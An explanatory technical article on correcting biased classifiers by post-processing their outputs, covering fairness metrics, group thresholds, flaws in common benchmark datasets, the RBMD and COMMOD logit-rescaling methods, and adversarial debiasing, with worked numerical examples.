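# Correcting a biased classifier by learned rescaling of its outputs, compared with retraining it for fairness

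## What does it mean to correct a classifier without retraining it?

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into classes, such as loan applicants to accept or refuse, or defendants at high or low risk. It can be accurate overall and still favour one demographic group over another. One way to correct this is to retrain the classifier with fairness built into its objective. That is not always practical, since the organisation using the classifier may not own it, or may have spent months checking it. Another way is to leave the classifier unchanged and adjust its outputs. In the oldest version, the user sets a separate cutoff score for each group. In newer versions, a small second model learns how much to adjust each person's score. Researchers call all of these methods post-processing.

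### From features to a decision

The classifier takes a person's features (such as income, existing debts and years in a job) and computes a single number, the logit. In logistic regression, the logit is a weighted sum of the features. In a neural network, it is the output of the last layer. The logit z can be any real number. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a score p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of the favourable outcome, such as the applicant repaying a loan. The inverse is z = log(p/(1 − p)), so a score of 0.8 corresponds to a logit of about 1.39, a score of 0.2 to about −1.39, and a score of 0.5 to zero. The bank accepts anyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off is normally 0.5, in which case the bank accepts anyone whose logit is positive.

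Training sets the model's parameters, such as the weights in that sum. Freezing the model means not changing them afterwards, so the same person always gets the same score. A correction is a function, learned after training, that changes the frozen model's output before anyone acts on it. Building the correction requires the scores but not the parameters, because the backwards formula recovers the logit from the score.

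### Measuring the disparity

The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as race or sex. A model trained without it can still treat the groups unequally, because other features may be correlated with it. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of neighbourhoods in US cities, which correlate so strongly with race that lenders have used them to deny loans systematically.

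Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and its model accepts 30 from A and 50 from B. Suppose also that the bank knows which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, although no real bank can know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would repay, and accepted | 24 | 45 |
| Would default | 60 | 40 |
| Would default, and accepted | 6 | 5 |
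| Accepted in all | 30 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 24/40 = 0.60 | 45/60 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 6/60 = 0.10 | 5/40 = 0.125 |

Demographic parity requires groups to receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Here the rates are 30% and 50%, so the model fails it. The p-rule divides the lower rate by the higher, giving 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. A value of 1 would mean parity, and a common benchmark is 0.8, after the "four-fifths rule". The p-rule depends on which outcome one counts. For the same decisions, the refusal rates are 70% and 50%, which give 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71.

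Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity on two grounds. A bank can satisfy it by picking good payers in one group and the same percentage of applicants at random in the other. And where the groups differ in repayment, it rules out even a perfect model, which in the example would accept 40 people from one group and 60 from the other, for a p-rule of 0.67. They proposed two criteria that use the true outcome. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires only one of these rates to be equal, usually the true positive rate, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The bank's model fails both criteria, since a good payer has a 60% chance of a loan in group A and a 75% chance in group B.

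The gap of 0.15 may be due to chance, because the groups have only 40 and 60 people. If the underlying true positive rates were equal, a gap that size would still appear about one time in nine. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits comparing a single figure with a fixed limit often flag noise in small groups, and proposes statistical tests instead.

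### Where to intervene, and why freeze the model

Ntoutsi and colleagues group methods for reducing bias by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling cases close to the decision boundary or weighting cases by group. In-processing, or retraining for fairness, adds a penalty or constraint on disparity to the training objective. Post-processing adjusts the model's outputs. Only post-processing works on a finished model, because the other two take effect only through training.

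The simplest reason to correct a finished model's outputs instead of retraining it is that someone else owns it. FICO scores, which US lenders use to judge credit risk, come from a proprietary formula that a lender who buys the scores can't retrain. Users of a model behind a query interface can't retrain it either, because they only send in features and get back a score. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) describes post-processing as most valuable for such pre-trained and black-box models.

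Sometimes the owner could retrain but has good reason not to. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people at the insurer AXA, describes how experts in non-life insurance fit pricing models by hand so that they can justify the prices and customers will tolerate them. A retrained model would have to go through that review again. A correction that changes few decisions leaves most of the reviewed work intact, though someone still has to review the changes.

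Correcting a classifier's outputs can also take less training than retraining the classifier. *FRAPPE* (2023), a framework that turns in-processing methods into post-processing ones, trains only the correction, which is often far simpler than the base model and so quicker to fit. Cruz and Hardt (2023) also point out in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that one post-processing program works with any model that produces scores, whereas many retraining methods need a custom version for each type of model.

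Correcting a frozen model's outputs does not make it a good model. Hardt and colleagues themselves advise looking first for better features and more data, and adjusting the outputs only when that is no longer possible.

### Group thresholds

Hardt and colleagues proposed the standard method with which later corrections are compared. It gives each group its own cut-off on the score and chooses the cut-offs to minimise the cost of errors, subject to the fairness criterion. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) still describes post-processing of this sort as a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates.

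To reach demographic parity, the bank could lower the cut-off for group A and raise it for group B until it accepts 40 applicants from each. To reach equal opportunity, it could keep group B's cut-off and lower group A's until it accepts 30 of the 40 good payers, a true positive rate of 0.75. Suppose it then also accepts 12 of group A's 60 defaulters instead of 6. The p-rule rises to 42/50, or 0.84. Overall accuracy stays at 79%, since the six additional good payers offset the six additional defaulters. But group A's false positive rate is now 0.20, against 0.125 in group B, so the classifier still fails equalized odds.

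Using one cut-off per group may not achieve equalized odds, because moving a cut-off changes the group's false positive and true positive rates together. As the bank relaxes the cut-off, this pair of rates traces the group's ROC curve from (0, 0), where the bank accepts nobody, to (1, 1), where it accepts everybody. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so the bank needs a point at the same height on each group's curve, and such points always exist if the curves are continuous. Equalized odds requires both rates to match, so the bank needs a point that lies on both curves. If the score separates good payers from bad ones better in group B, that group's curve may lie above group A's all the way between the endpoints, and the curves then meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are useless to the bank.

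Hardt and colleagues get round this by using chance. A bank that chooses at random between two cut-offs for a group can reach any point on the straight line between the two corresponding points of the group's curve. Group B sits at (0.125, 0.75). If the bank keeps that cut-off with probability 0.8 and otherwise uses one so strict that nobody passes, group B moves to 0.8 × (0.125, 0.75) = (0.10, 0.60). Group A is already at that point, so equalized odds holds. On average, the bank now accepts 36 of group B's 60 good payers and 4 of its 40 defaulters. That means ten people in group B lose their loans at random, while nobody in group A gains one, and accuracy drops from 79% to 75%.

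The general solution uses two cut-offs for each group that needs them. Applicants above the higher cut-off get a loan, applicants below the lower one do not, and those in between are decided at random. The best attainable point lies on whichever group's curve is lowest, so no group can have better error rates than those achievable for the group that the model predicts worst. If the frozen model returns only a yes or a no, the correction consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of group and answer, and a small linear program finds the best ones.

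Hardt and colleagues measured how each criterion affects profit by applying thresholds to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. Their hypothetical lender profits from a loan if the chance of no default exceeds 82%. The lender earns the most with no fairness constraint and the best cut-off for each group. A single cut-off for everyone keeps 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the single cut-off, black applicants who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than others, while demographic parity reversed the imbalance.

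### Score only, or all the features

A group threshold's decision depends only on a person's score and group, and sometimes on a random draw. Hardt and colleagues call such a decision rule "derived". Two members of group A with a score of 0.45 must get the same decision, or the same odds if the rule is randomized, even if one has a steady job and the other has none. Building the rule requires only the joint statistics of score, group and true outcome, not the raw features.

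An all-features correction uses the applicant's features again to adjust the model's output. Di Gennaro and colleagues train a small neural network to compute a factor from the features, then multiply the frozen model's logit by that factor. *FRAPPE* instead adds an amount computed from the features. With either method, one of the two applicants at 0.45 may move above 0.5 while the other stays at 0.45.

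This matters most when an applicant's group is unknown or may not be asked about. A correction is group-aware if it receives the sensitive attribute when in use, and group-blind otherwise. A group-blind, score-only correction treats everyone with the same score alike, so it can only choose which scores to accept. An all-features correction can work without the group because other features contain information about it. The same features that introduced a disparity into the model, such as neighbourhood, can help remove it. The correction still needs the sensitive attribute during its own training, to learn which of this information matters. Of the twelve post-processing methods that Di Gennaro and colleagues tabulate, seven require the attribute when in use, which can cause legal and practical problems.

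Using all the features also makes the correction more powerful and less predictable. A correction based only on the score cannot recover information missing from the score. One that uses every feature has the same inputs as the base model, and with enough capacity it could learn the whole task from scratch and override the frozen model everywhere, in effect replacing it. Di Gennaro and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows as the rescaling factor moves away from 1, the value that leaves the output unchanged.

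### The datasets behind the evidence

Most experiments on these methods use a handful of public datasets, so flaws in those datasets affect the results. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) covered 558 articles published between 2014 and June 2021 and found that Adult was used 118 times, COMPAS 81, German Credit 35 and Law School 17. The pattern continues in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), which lists 48 studies using Adult, 37 using German Credit and 30 using COMPAS. In *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Simson, Fabris and colleagues criticise this narrow selection and offer a corpus of 44 datasets to replace it.

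| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | US survey, 1994 |
| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years | 7,214 (6,172 after the usual cleaning) | Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 20,798 in one common version | US students who entered in 1991 |
| German Credit | Punctual repayment of a loan | 1,000 | A bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 |
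| ACS tasks | Five outcomes, from income to commuting time | 0.6 to 3.2 million each | US Census Bureau survey, 2018 |

The main defect of the Adult dataset is its $50,000 income threshold. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, rebuilt the dataset from census records and found that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Since nearly nine in ten people in those groups fall below the threshold, a model can guess "below" for them and usually be right. A plain logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% on Black people and 92.7% on women, the reverse of the usual pattern. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold to around $25,000, reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more than it did near $50,000. Results on Adult may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost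 by making a model fair.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the dataset in 2016 to audit it for racial bias. The label records re-arrest, not re-offending, so it reflects where the police patrol as well as what people do. A model with equal error rates on these labels may have quite unequal error rates for actual re-offending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica mistakenly kept 998 repeat offenders whom its own two-year rule should have excluded, which raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Removing them hardly changes the COMPAS score's false positive and false negative rates. Some researchers now use the data with an explicit caveat. For example, *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) includes it only for technical comparison with an earlier paper.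 Here, too, a "positive" prediction is bad for the person, so a p-rule means little unless the reader knows which outcome it counts.

The Law School data come from a study that, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), covered about 23,000 of the roughly 40,000 students who began law school in autumn 1991. In the version that *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes, 84% of students are white, and the pass rate is 92.1% for white students and 72.3% for the rest. It is easy to score well on this dataset because passes outnumber failures eight to one. A rule that predicts a pass for everybody learns nothing from the data, but it has a p-rule of exactly 1, which is perfect parity, and its accuracy of 89% is less than two points below the 90.7% of the survey's logistic regression. Papers also use the name "Law School" for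 different data. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) uses a version with 22,407 students and predicts grades, while *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses a separate dataset of over 100,000 applications to 25 schools in the 2000s.

German Credit is half a century old and has only 1,000 records, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019). It contains only people who got a loan, with bad payers deliberately over-represented. Worse for fairness research, nobody can tell the applicants' sex from it, because one code covers both married, separated or divorced women and single men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found papers that still used "sex" from this file years after the corrected documentation appeared. Their comparisons between men and women are noisy at best.

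Ding and colleagues built the ACS tasks, named after the American Community Survey, to replace Adult. The five tasks are to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has public health insurance (among people under 65 with incomes below $30,000), lives at the same address as a year ago (among people aged 18 to 35), has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The data are large, well documented and recent by the standards of the field. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses them in place of Adult among its eight evaluations. However, they cover only the United States, and the predicted outcome, such as a long commute, is often not a decision that an institution makes. On the address task, logistic regression is barely more accurate than always giving the more common answer, at 73.7% against 73.6%. Results also depend on the state. When Ding and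 colleagues used group thresholds to impose demographic parity on the income task, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in some states and by close to five in others.

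## How does rescaling the logits change decisions?

Di Gennaro and colleagues call their all-features correction, which multiplies each person's logit by a learned factor, Ratio-Based Model Debiasing (RBMD). They presented it at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. If z(x) is the frozen model's logit for a person with features x, the corrected score is

g(x) = σ(r(x) · z(x)).

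Here σ is the formula that turns a logit into a score. A neural network with two hidden layers computes the rescaling factor r(x), a single number, from the features. A factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged. A factor of 2 raises a score of 0.8 to 0.94, and a factor of 0.5 lowers the same score to 0.67. The bank then accepts anyone whose corrected score exceeds 0.5.

### Training the factor

Training looks for the network that minimises a sum of three terms, averaged over the people in the training data:

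loss = L(g, y) − λ_fair · A + λ_ratio · (r − 1)²

| Term | What it measures | Data it needs besides the features and the frozen score |
|---|---|---|
| L(g, y) | Inaccuracy of the corrected score | The true outcome |
| A | Error of an adversary that guesses the group from the corrected logit | The sensitive attribute |
| (r − 1)² | Distance of the factor from 1 | None |

The first term is the cross-entropy, −log of the probability that the corrected score assigns to the observed outcome. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the adversary's predictions get worse. The user chooses the two weights, λ_fair and λ_ratio. A larger λ_fair reduces disparity, and a larger λ_ratio keeps the corrected scores closer to the frozen ones.

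After training, the correction is group-blind because it needs only a person's features and frozen score. Training also requires true outcomes, which can be hard to obtain. A lender, for example, learns who repays only from the people it accepted, but a correction would mostly affect the people it refused. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in an additive correction by measuring inaccuracy against the frozen model's own scores. But such a correction cannot learn where the frozen model is wrong. RBMD can, and even with λ_fair at zero it may move r away from 1 because that improves accuracy.

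### Only a negative factor reverses a decision

With a cut-off of 0.5, the decision depends only on the sign of the logit. Multiplying the logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so it doesn't change the decision.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfident classifiers, relies on this. It multiplies all logits by one positive factor, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that the model's accuracy stays exactly as it was. Letting the factor differ from person to person makes no difference to this. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) predicts a separate temperature for each case, and that too can leave accuracy unaffected. So RBMD can alter the p-rule only because its network may output negative numbers. Di Gennaro and colleagues make the same observation: a prediction changes only when the ratio is negative.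 (A factor of exactly zero gives a score of 0.5, which the bank refuses, but a network hardly ever outputs exactly zero.)

A negative factor also reverses the ranking of applicants who share it. Suppose three applicants with frozen scores of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.80 all get a factor of −0.1. Their scores become 0.57, 0.505 and 0.47. The bank now refuses the applicant whom the frozen model scored highest, and the one it scored lowest has the highest score. Adding the same amount to all three logits would have kept the applicants in order. The network can limit the damage by giving negative factors only to kinds of people whom the frozen model nearly always refuses. That may be roughly what happened on the Law School data, where most of RBMD's changes went from the unfavourable class to the favourable one.

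Multiplying a logit of zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so RBMD cannot change a score of exactly 0.5. Few people have exactly that score, but scores close to it are hard to change by much. For example, changing a logit from −0.01 to +0.05 requires a factor of −5.

All of this assumes a cut-off of 0.5, which both of the team's papers use. The hypothetical lender in the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues required an 82% chance of no default, which corresponds to a logit of 1.52. At that cut-off, an applicant with a score of 0.80 would get a loan with a factor of 1.1, so positive factors can change decisions. An applicant at 0.45 would need a factor of about −7.6 to get a loan, but one at 0.05 would need only −0.52. A lender can subtract 1.52 from every logit before rescaling, so that zero marks the cut-off again and positive factors leave decisions unchanged.

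### The price of a change

If r is negative, then (r − 1)² is greater than 1. Every changed decision therefore adds more than 1 to the third term of the loss, however close the original decision was.

The average penalty over a set of people is therefore an upper limit on the fraction whose decisions change, because each change adds more than 1 to the total. If the average is 0.08, at most 8% of them can have a changed decision. The actual fraction can be lower, since a factor of 3 adds 4 to the total without changing a decision. Di Gennaro and colleagues checked the effect on the Law School dataset by holding λ_fair at 1.5 and varying λ_ratio. Raising λ_ratio concentrated the factors around 1, and lowering it pushed more of them below zero.

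The penalty on departures from the frozen model doesn't steer changes towards borderline cases, where the model was unsure, though one might expect it to. Suppose the correction has to bring two refused applicants, with scores of 0.45 and 0.05, to a logit of +0.05, just above the threshold for approval.

| | Score 0.45 | Score 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen logit | −0.20 | −2.94 |
| Factor required | −0.25 | −0.017 |
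| Ratio penalty, (r − 1)² | 1.56 | 1.03 |
| Amount an additive correction adds | 0.25 | 2.99 |
| Square of that amount | 0.06 | 9.0 |
| Expected rise in cross-entropy | 0.008 | 0.52 |

A squared penalty on an additive correction is over a hundred times higher for the hopeless case than for the borderline one, but the ratio penalty is a third lower. This is because the hopeless case's large negative logit needs only a tiny negative factor to become slightly positive, while the borderline case's small negative logit needs a larger negative factor to reach the same value.

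So the accuracy term has to determine which applicant's decision changes. The last row assumes that the frozen scores are correct probabilities, so that 45% of applicants like the borderline one would repay and 5% of those like the other. With λ_ratio at 0.25, the accuracy term and ratio penalty add up to 0.40 for the borderline applicant and 0.78 for the other, which favors changing the borderline applicant's decision. Once λ_ratio exceeds about 0.97, the order reverses. Di Gennaro and colleagues tried RBMD with values up to 0.25 on Law School and up to 4 on COMPAS.

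That reversal depends on both applicants having to reach +0.05. If they only need to barely cross zero, both ratio penalties are just over 1, and the accuracy term determines the choice at any value of λ_ratio. The exact value of the corrected logit still matters in training, because the adversary uses it rather than the yes-or-no decision.

Reject-option classification, an older group-aware method, is instead designed to change only borderline cases. *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, explains that the user sets a band around 0.5, within which members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. Decisions outside the band stay the same. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, the method would accept a group A applicant at 0.45 and still refuse one at 0.05.

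The method in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* averages the frozen score with that of a simpler second model, using weights that can depend on the features. If the second model gives the applicant at 0.45 a score of 0.70, then weights of 0.6 on the frozen score and 0.4 on the second produce 0.55, an acceptance. Averaging can also move a score of 0.5. But because the average lies between the two scores, the decision can change only where the two models disagree on it.

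### COMMOD: fewer changes, and simpler ones

The same team extended RBMD into a method called COMMOD, for "concept-based minimal model debiasing". In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) make limiting the number of changed decisions a goal in its own right. They look for the most accurate model that meets a required level of fairness and differs from the frozen model on at most a share p of decisions. Setting p to 0 allows no changes, while setting it to 1 removes the limit and leaves the ordinary problem of training a fair classifier.

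Their main argument for limiting changes is that it saves expert review, as described earlier. They also cite a 2023 study by Krco and colleagues, in which some fairness methods changed far more decisions than others with similar accuracy and fairness, and research on weather forecasts suggesting that people lose trust in predictions that keep shifting. Of the 18 post-processing methods in the team's comparison, only COMMOD and FRAPPE, the additive alternative, limit changes, work with any model and do not need the sensitive attribute when in use. Even when few decisions change, the count does not show whose decisions they were or whether those people were a sensible choice.

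COMMOD keeps RBMD's formula, adversary and (r − 1)² penalty, which stands in for the limit p during training, but it computes r with a different network. This network first reduces the features to a handful of "concepts", each a weighted sum of features, and then computes r as a weighted sum of the concepts. In the bank's case, one concept might combine existing debts with years in the job. Two further penalties keep the concepts readable. A sparsity term sums the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, so each concept involves few features. A diversity term compares the weights of each pair of concepts and discourages duplicates.

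COMMOD's factor is a weighted sum of concepts that are themselves weighted sums of the features, so it has the form r(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The concepts therefore make the factor easier to explain but no more flexible. The equation r(x) = 0 defines a flat boundary through the space of features, and COMMOD reverses the decision for everybody on the negative side, whether the frozen model accepted or refused them. If the frozen model is a logistic regression, its logit z is also a weighted sum of the features, and the corrected model accepts the people for whom r and z are both positive or both negative.

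Such a simple factor seems to be enough on the Law School dataset, where Di Gennaro and colleagues compared it with networks of two and three hidden layers and found similar combinations of accuracy and p-rule.

### How far a fixed number of changes can go

Di Gennaro and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of changed decisions too small to reach parity, the p-rule rises most when the changes are either all new acceptances in the disadvantaged group or all new refusals in the other. The bank from the earlier example accepts 30 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. It could change five decisions in the following ways.

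| Changes | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | p-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five more acceptances in A | 35 | 50 | 0.700 |
| Three acceptances in A, two refusals in B | 33 | 48 | 0.688 |
| One acceptance in A, four refusals in B | 31 | 46 | 0.674 |
| Five more refusals in B | 30 | 45 | 0.667 |

With *a* acceptances and 5 − *a* refusals, the p-rule is (30 + *a*)/(45 + *a*). Replacing a refusal with an acceptance adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator, which always raises a fraction below 1. So the p-rule is highest when the bank uses all five changes on acceptances.

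The answer can be reversed when the groups differ in size, because the effect of each changed decision depends on the number of people accepted in that group, not the rate. Suppose group A has 900 applicants, of whom the bank accepts 270, and group B still has 100, of whom it accepts 50. The rates are 30% and 50%, as before. Five more acceptances in A now raise the p-rule only from 0.60 to 0.61, whereas five more refusals in B raise it to 0.67. So when the disadvantaged group is larger, a few changed decisions may raise the p-rule most if the bank refuses more applicants in the smaller group and accepts no one new.

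The theorem doesn't account for accuracy, and using it directly requires knowing each person's group. COMMOD isn't given the group, so it cannot pick five people from group A. It can only reverse decisions in a region of the feature space where most people are likely to belong to A. If the region holds five refused applicants from A and three from B, accepting all eight brings the acceptance counts to 35 and 53 and raises the p-rule to 0.66, which is less than accepting only the five from A would achieve.

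Di Gennaro and colleagues state a similar rule for equalized odds, which they measure as the sum of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Under their rule, all changes should go to whichever gap shrinks more per change. The rule can be right only until one of the gaps closes. The original bank has gaps of 0.15 and 0.025. Accepting six more good payers in A and refusing one more defaulter in B closes both, but using all seven changes on one gap leaves the other unchanged.

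### Results on Law School and COMPAS

Both papers use the Law School and COMPAS datasets, with race as the sensitive attribute. They train on a random 70% of each dataset and test on the remaining 30%. In both, the frozen model is a logistic regression trained for accuracy alone. On Law School it is 79.7% accurate with a p-rule of 0.28, and on COMPAS it is 65.8% accurate with a p-rule of 0.63.

In the version of Law School described earlier, predicting a pass for everybody is 89% accurate, so the team's Law School figures must come from a different version or a different label and can't be compared with other papers' results on that dataset. On COMPAS, predicting "no re-arrest" for everybody is about 55% accurate and has a p-rule of 1, so the useful trade-offs between accuracy and fairness lie within a range of about eleven percentage points of accuracy.

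One of the competitors, adversarial debiasing, retrains for fairness by training a new classifier against an adversary. Linear post-processing (LPP) is a correction with group-blind and group-aware versions. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) explains that LPP estimates each person's probability of every combination of group and true outcome, then classifies by a weighted sum of those probabilities, using linear programming to find the weights. Reject-option classification is the other group-aware competitor. The COMMOD paper adds FRAPPE as a competitor.

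At a given p-rule, RBMD was more accurate than group-blind LPP on Law School, matched it on COMPAS, and came close to adversarial debiasing on both. Group-aware LPP was more accurate than RBMD, as was reject-option classification on COMPAS. Similarly, COMMOD outperformed LPP on Law School and FRAPPE on COMPAS, and roughly matched each of them on the other dataset. Since neither RBMD nor COMMOD offers a better trade-off between accuracy and disparity than existing methods, their advantage must lie in how few decisions they change.

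To compare runs with similar fairness and accuracy, Di Gennaro and colleagues sorted all runs into a grid of 16 cells by p-rule and accuracy, using the quartiles of adversarial debiasing as boundaries. Within each cell, they computed the average share of test decisions that differed from the frozen model's. RBMD had the lowest share in every cell they compared except one on COMPAS, where group-aware LPP was lower by a margin well within the noise. They found the same pattern for COMMOD, with little difference among the least fair models, which all resemble the frozen model. On Law School, they repeated the comparison with boundaries taken from LPP and from reject-option classification to check that the result did not depend on the choice of cells.

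However, the cells are wide. On Law School, the lowest p-rule cell runs from 0 to 0.559 and the highest from 0.872 to 1. If one method's runs fall near the less fair edge of a cell and another's near the fairer edge, the first will tend to show fewer changes, even if both need the same number of changes to reach a given level of fairness. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap in changes, because the gap is consistent, but narrower cells would have been more convincing.

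In a single run on Law School, RBMD with a linear factor raised the p-rule from 0.28 to 0.78, while accuracy fell by almost ten points to 70%. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of decisions changed, so the rescaling must have changed almost 10% of decisions, if not more.

On COMPAS, one COMMOD run changed 8% of decisions, raising the p-rule from 0.60 to 0.78 and lowering accuracy from 66% to 62%. Each change makes a right decision wrong or a wrong one right, so for eight changes per hundred people to lower accuracy by four points, about six must have been errors and two corrections. The frozen model had therefore been right in about 75% of the cases that COMMOD reversed (between 68% and 83%, allowing for rounding), compared with 66% over the whole dataset. Reversing decisions at random would have lowered accuracy less per change, and reversing borderline ones would have lowered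 it hardly at all.

This is a single run, chosen to illustrate the explanations and not for its accuracy. But it is consistent with the derivation above, in which the ratio penalty does not direct changes to borderline cases. It is also consistent with the fact that a group-blind correction must reverse decisions across whole regions of the feature space, including confident ones.

### Can a person follow the changes?

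Di Gennaro and colleagues tested this by training a small decision tree to predict which people's decisions had changed. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, so if two or three questions predict the changes well, an expert can describe them in a sentence. They graded the trees by F1 score, which is high only if a tree finds most of the changed cases and wrongly flags few others. For runs with similar accuracy and p-rule, the trees generally described RBMD's changes with fewer questions than its competitors' changes. One two-question tree for Law School used the law school's cluster (a grouping of similar schools), family income and admission test score to predict which students' decisions had changed.

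Averaged over five runs, COMMOD did better on this test than FRAPPE and adversarial debiasing at every tree depth. Some of that advantage comes from its design, since all of COMMOD's changes lie on one side of a flat boundary that depends on few features. Its concepts also overlapped less and used fewer features than those of a FRAPPE correction with the same linear structure, as expected, since COMMOD penalises overlap and extra features during training.

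Di Gennaro and colleagues trained FRAPPE and COMMOD to similar accuracy, p-rule and number of changes on the Law School dataset. They then replaced FRAPPE's additive term with a decision tree fitted to imitate it, so that it too would be readable. The p-rule fell sharply at every tree depth they tried. At least on this dataset, building a simple correction from the start preserved more fairness than simplifying a finished one.

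In the COMPAS run, COMMOD had two concepts. One, with a weight of 0.41, responded mostly to older people, and the other, with a weight of −0.23, to a particular category of crime. A decision changes only when r is negative, so a concept with a positive weight pushes towards a change only for people on whom the concept itself is negative. An auditor who read a positive weight as "more likely to change" would get it backwards. An auditor can learn from the concepts that a correction reverses decisions for people of a certain age and charge, but not whether those decisions should have been different.

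### A linear frozen model and two small datasets

RBMD and COMMOD need only scores and features, so in principle they work with any frozen model. The reported experiments test them only on logistic regression, an unusually easy case because the correction is more flexible than the model it corrects. Even when the factor r and the logit z are both linear, their product gives a decision boundary with two flat surfaces, one where r is zero and one where z is zero, whereas a logistic regression on the same features has only one. Since the accuracy term uses true outcomes, the correction may be fixing some of the frozen model's errors, which could offset part of the accuracy lost to fairness. There would be less to gain from correcting a strong model. A large neural network may also give very confident scores even where it is wrong, and it is an open question how well a rescaling factor trained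 against an adversary would work on logits of 10 or −10.

The test sets are also small. After the usual cleaning, 30% of COMPAS is about 1,850 people, so any measured accuracy has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same people is more precise, but a one-point difference between them still means little. The 8% of decisions that changed in the COMPAS run would be about 150 people.

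The way the team chose settings adds to the uncertainty. They ran each method with many hyperparameter values and plotted the resulting accuracy and p-rule on the test data. Someone deploying the method has to choose a setting before seeing those results, so they will usually do somewhat worse than the best points on the plot. COMMOD has at least three weights to tune, one more than RBMD, which gives it more chances to do well by luck.

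Additive corrections have so far been the ones tested on stronger frozen models. Eberhard and colleagues corrected XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, and obtained about the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy as adversarial debiasing. There is no comparable evidence for the multiplicative form yet. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, published two years after RBMD, mentions RBMD only as related work and aims to improve on FRAPPE instead.

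## How does an adversary train the correction to be fair?

The adversary in RBMD and COMMOD is trained to predict a person's group from the corrected logit. If its predictions are more accurate than chance, the logit still contains information about the group, and training changes the correction's weights to remove it. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) introduced this technique, called adversarial debiasing, for training whole classifiers.

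### The update rule

Zhang and colleagues call the classifier the predictor. It has weights W and a loss L_P, which measures its errors on the outcome. The adversary has weights U and a loss L_A, which measures its errors on the group. At each step the adversary adjusts U to lower L_A, and the predictor moves W in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A.

All the gradients here are with respect to W, and proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. The first term lowers the prediction loss. The second, the projection, keeps lowering the prediction loss from making the group easier to guess. The last raises the adversary's loss, with a strength α that the user sets.

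Suppose the predictor has two weights, ∇L_P is (2, 3), ∇L_A is (1, 0) and α is 1. Without the projection, the expression is (1, 3), so both weights fall. Lowering the first weight also lowers L_A, so the step helps the adversary even though the last term opposes it. The projection is (2, 0), and subtracting it gives (−1, 3). Now the first weight rises, which raises L_A, while the second still falls. The prediction loss still falls, but by 7 per unit of step size instead of 11.

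RBMD's objective is a weighted difference of losses with no projection, and Eberhard and colleagues also write the update without one. In the example, α would then have to exceed 2 before the step stopped helping the adversary. But omitting the projection lets the user choose a compromise between accuracy and disparity by choosing α, because training can settle wherever ∇L_P equals α∇L_A. With the projection, training can settle only where ∇L_A is zero, whatever the value of α.

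### What the adversary receives

The fairness criterion determines the adversary's inputs.

| Criterion | Adversary's inputs | People it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The output | Everyone |
| Equalized odds | The output and the true outcome | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | The output | Only people with one true outcome, such as good payers |

The output here is the score or logit, because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient.

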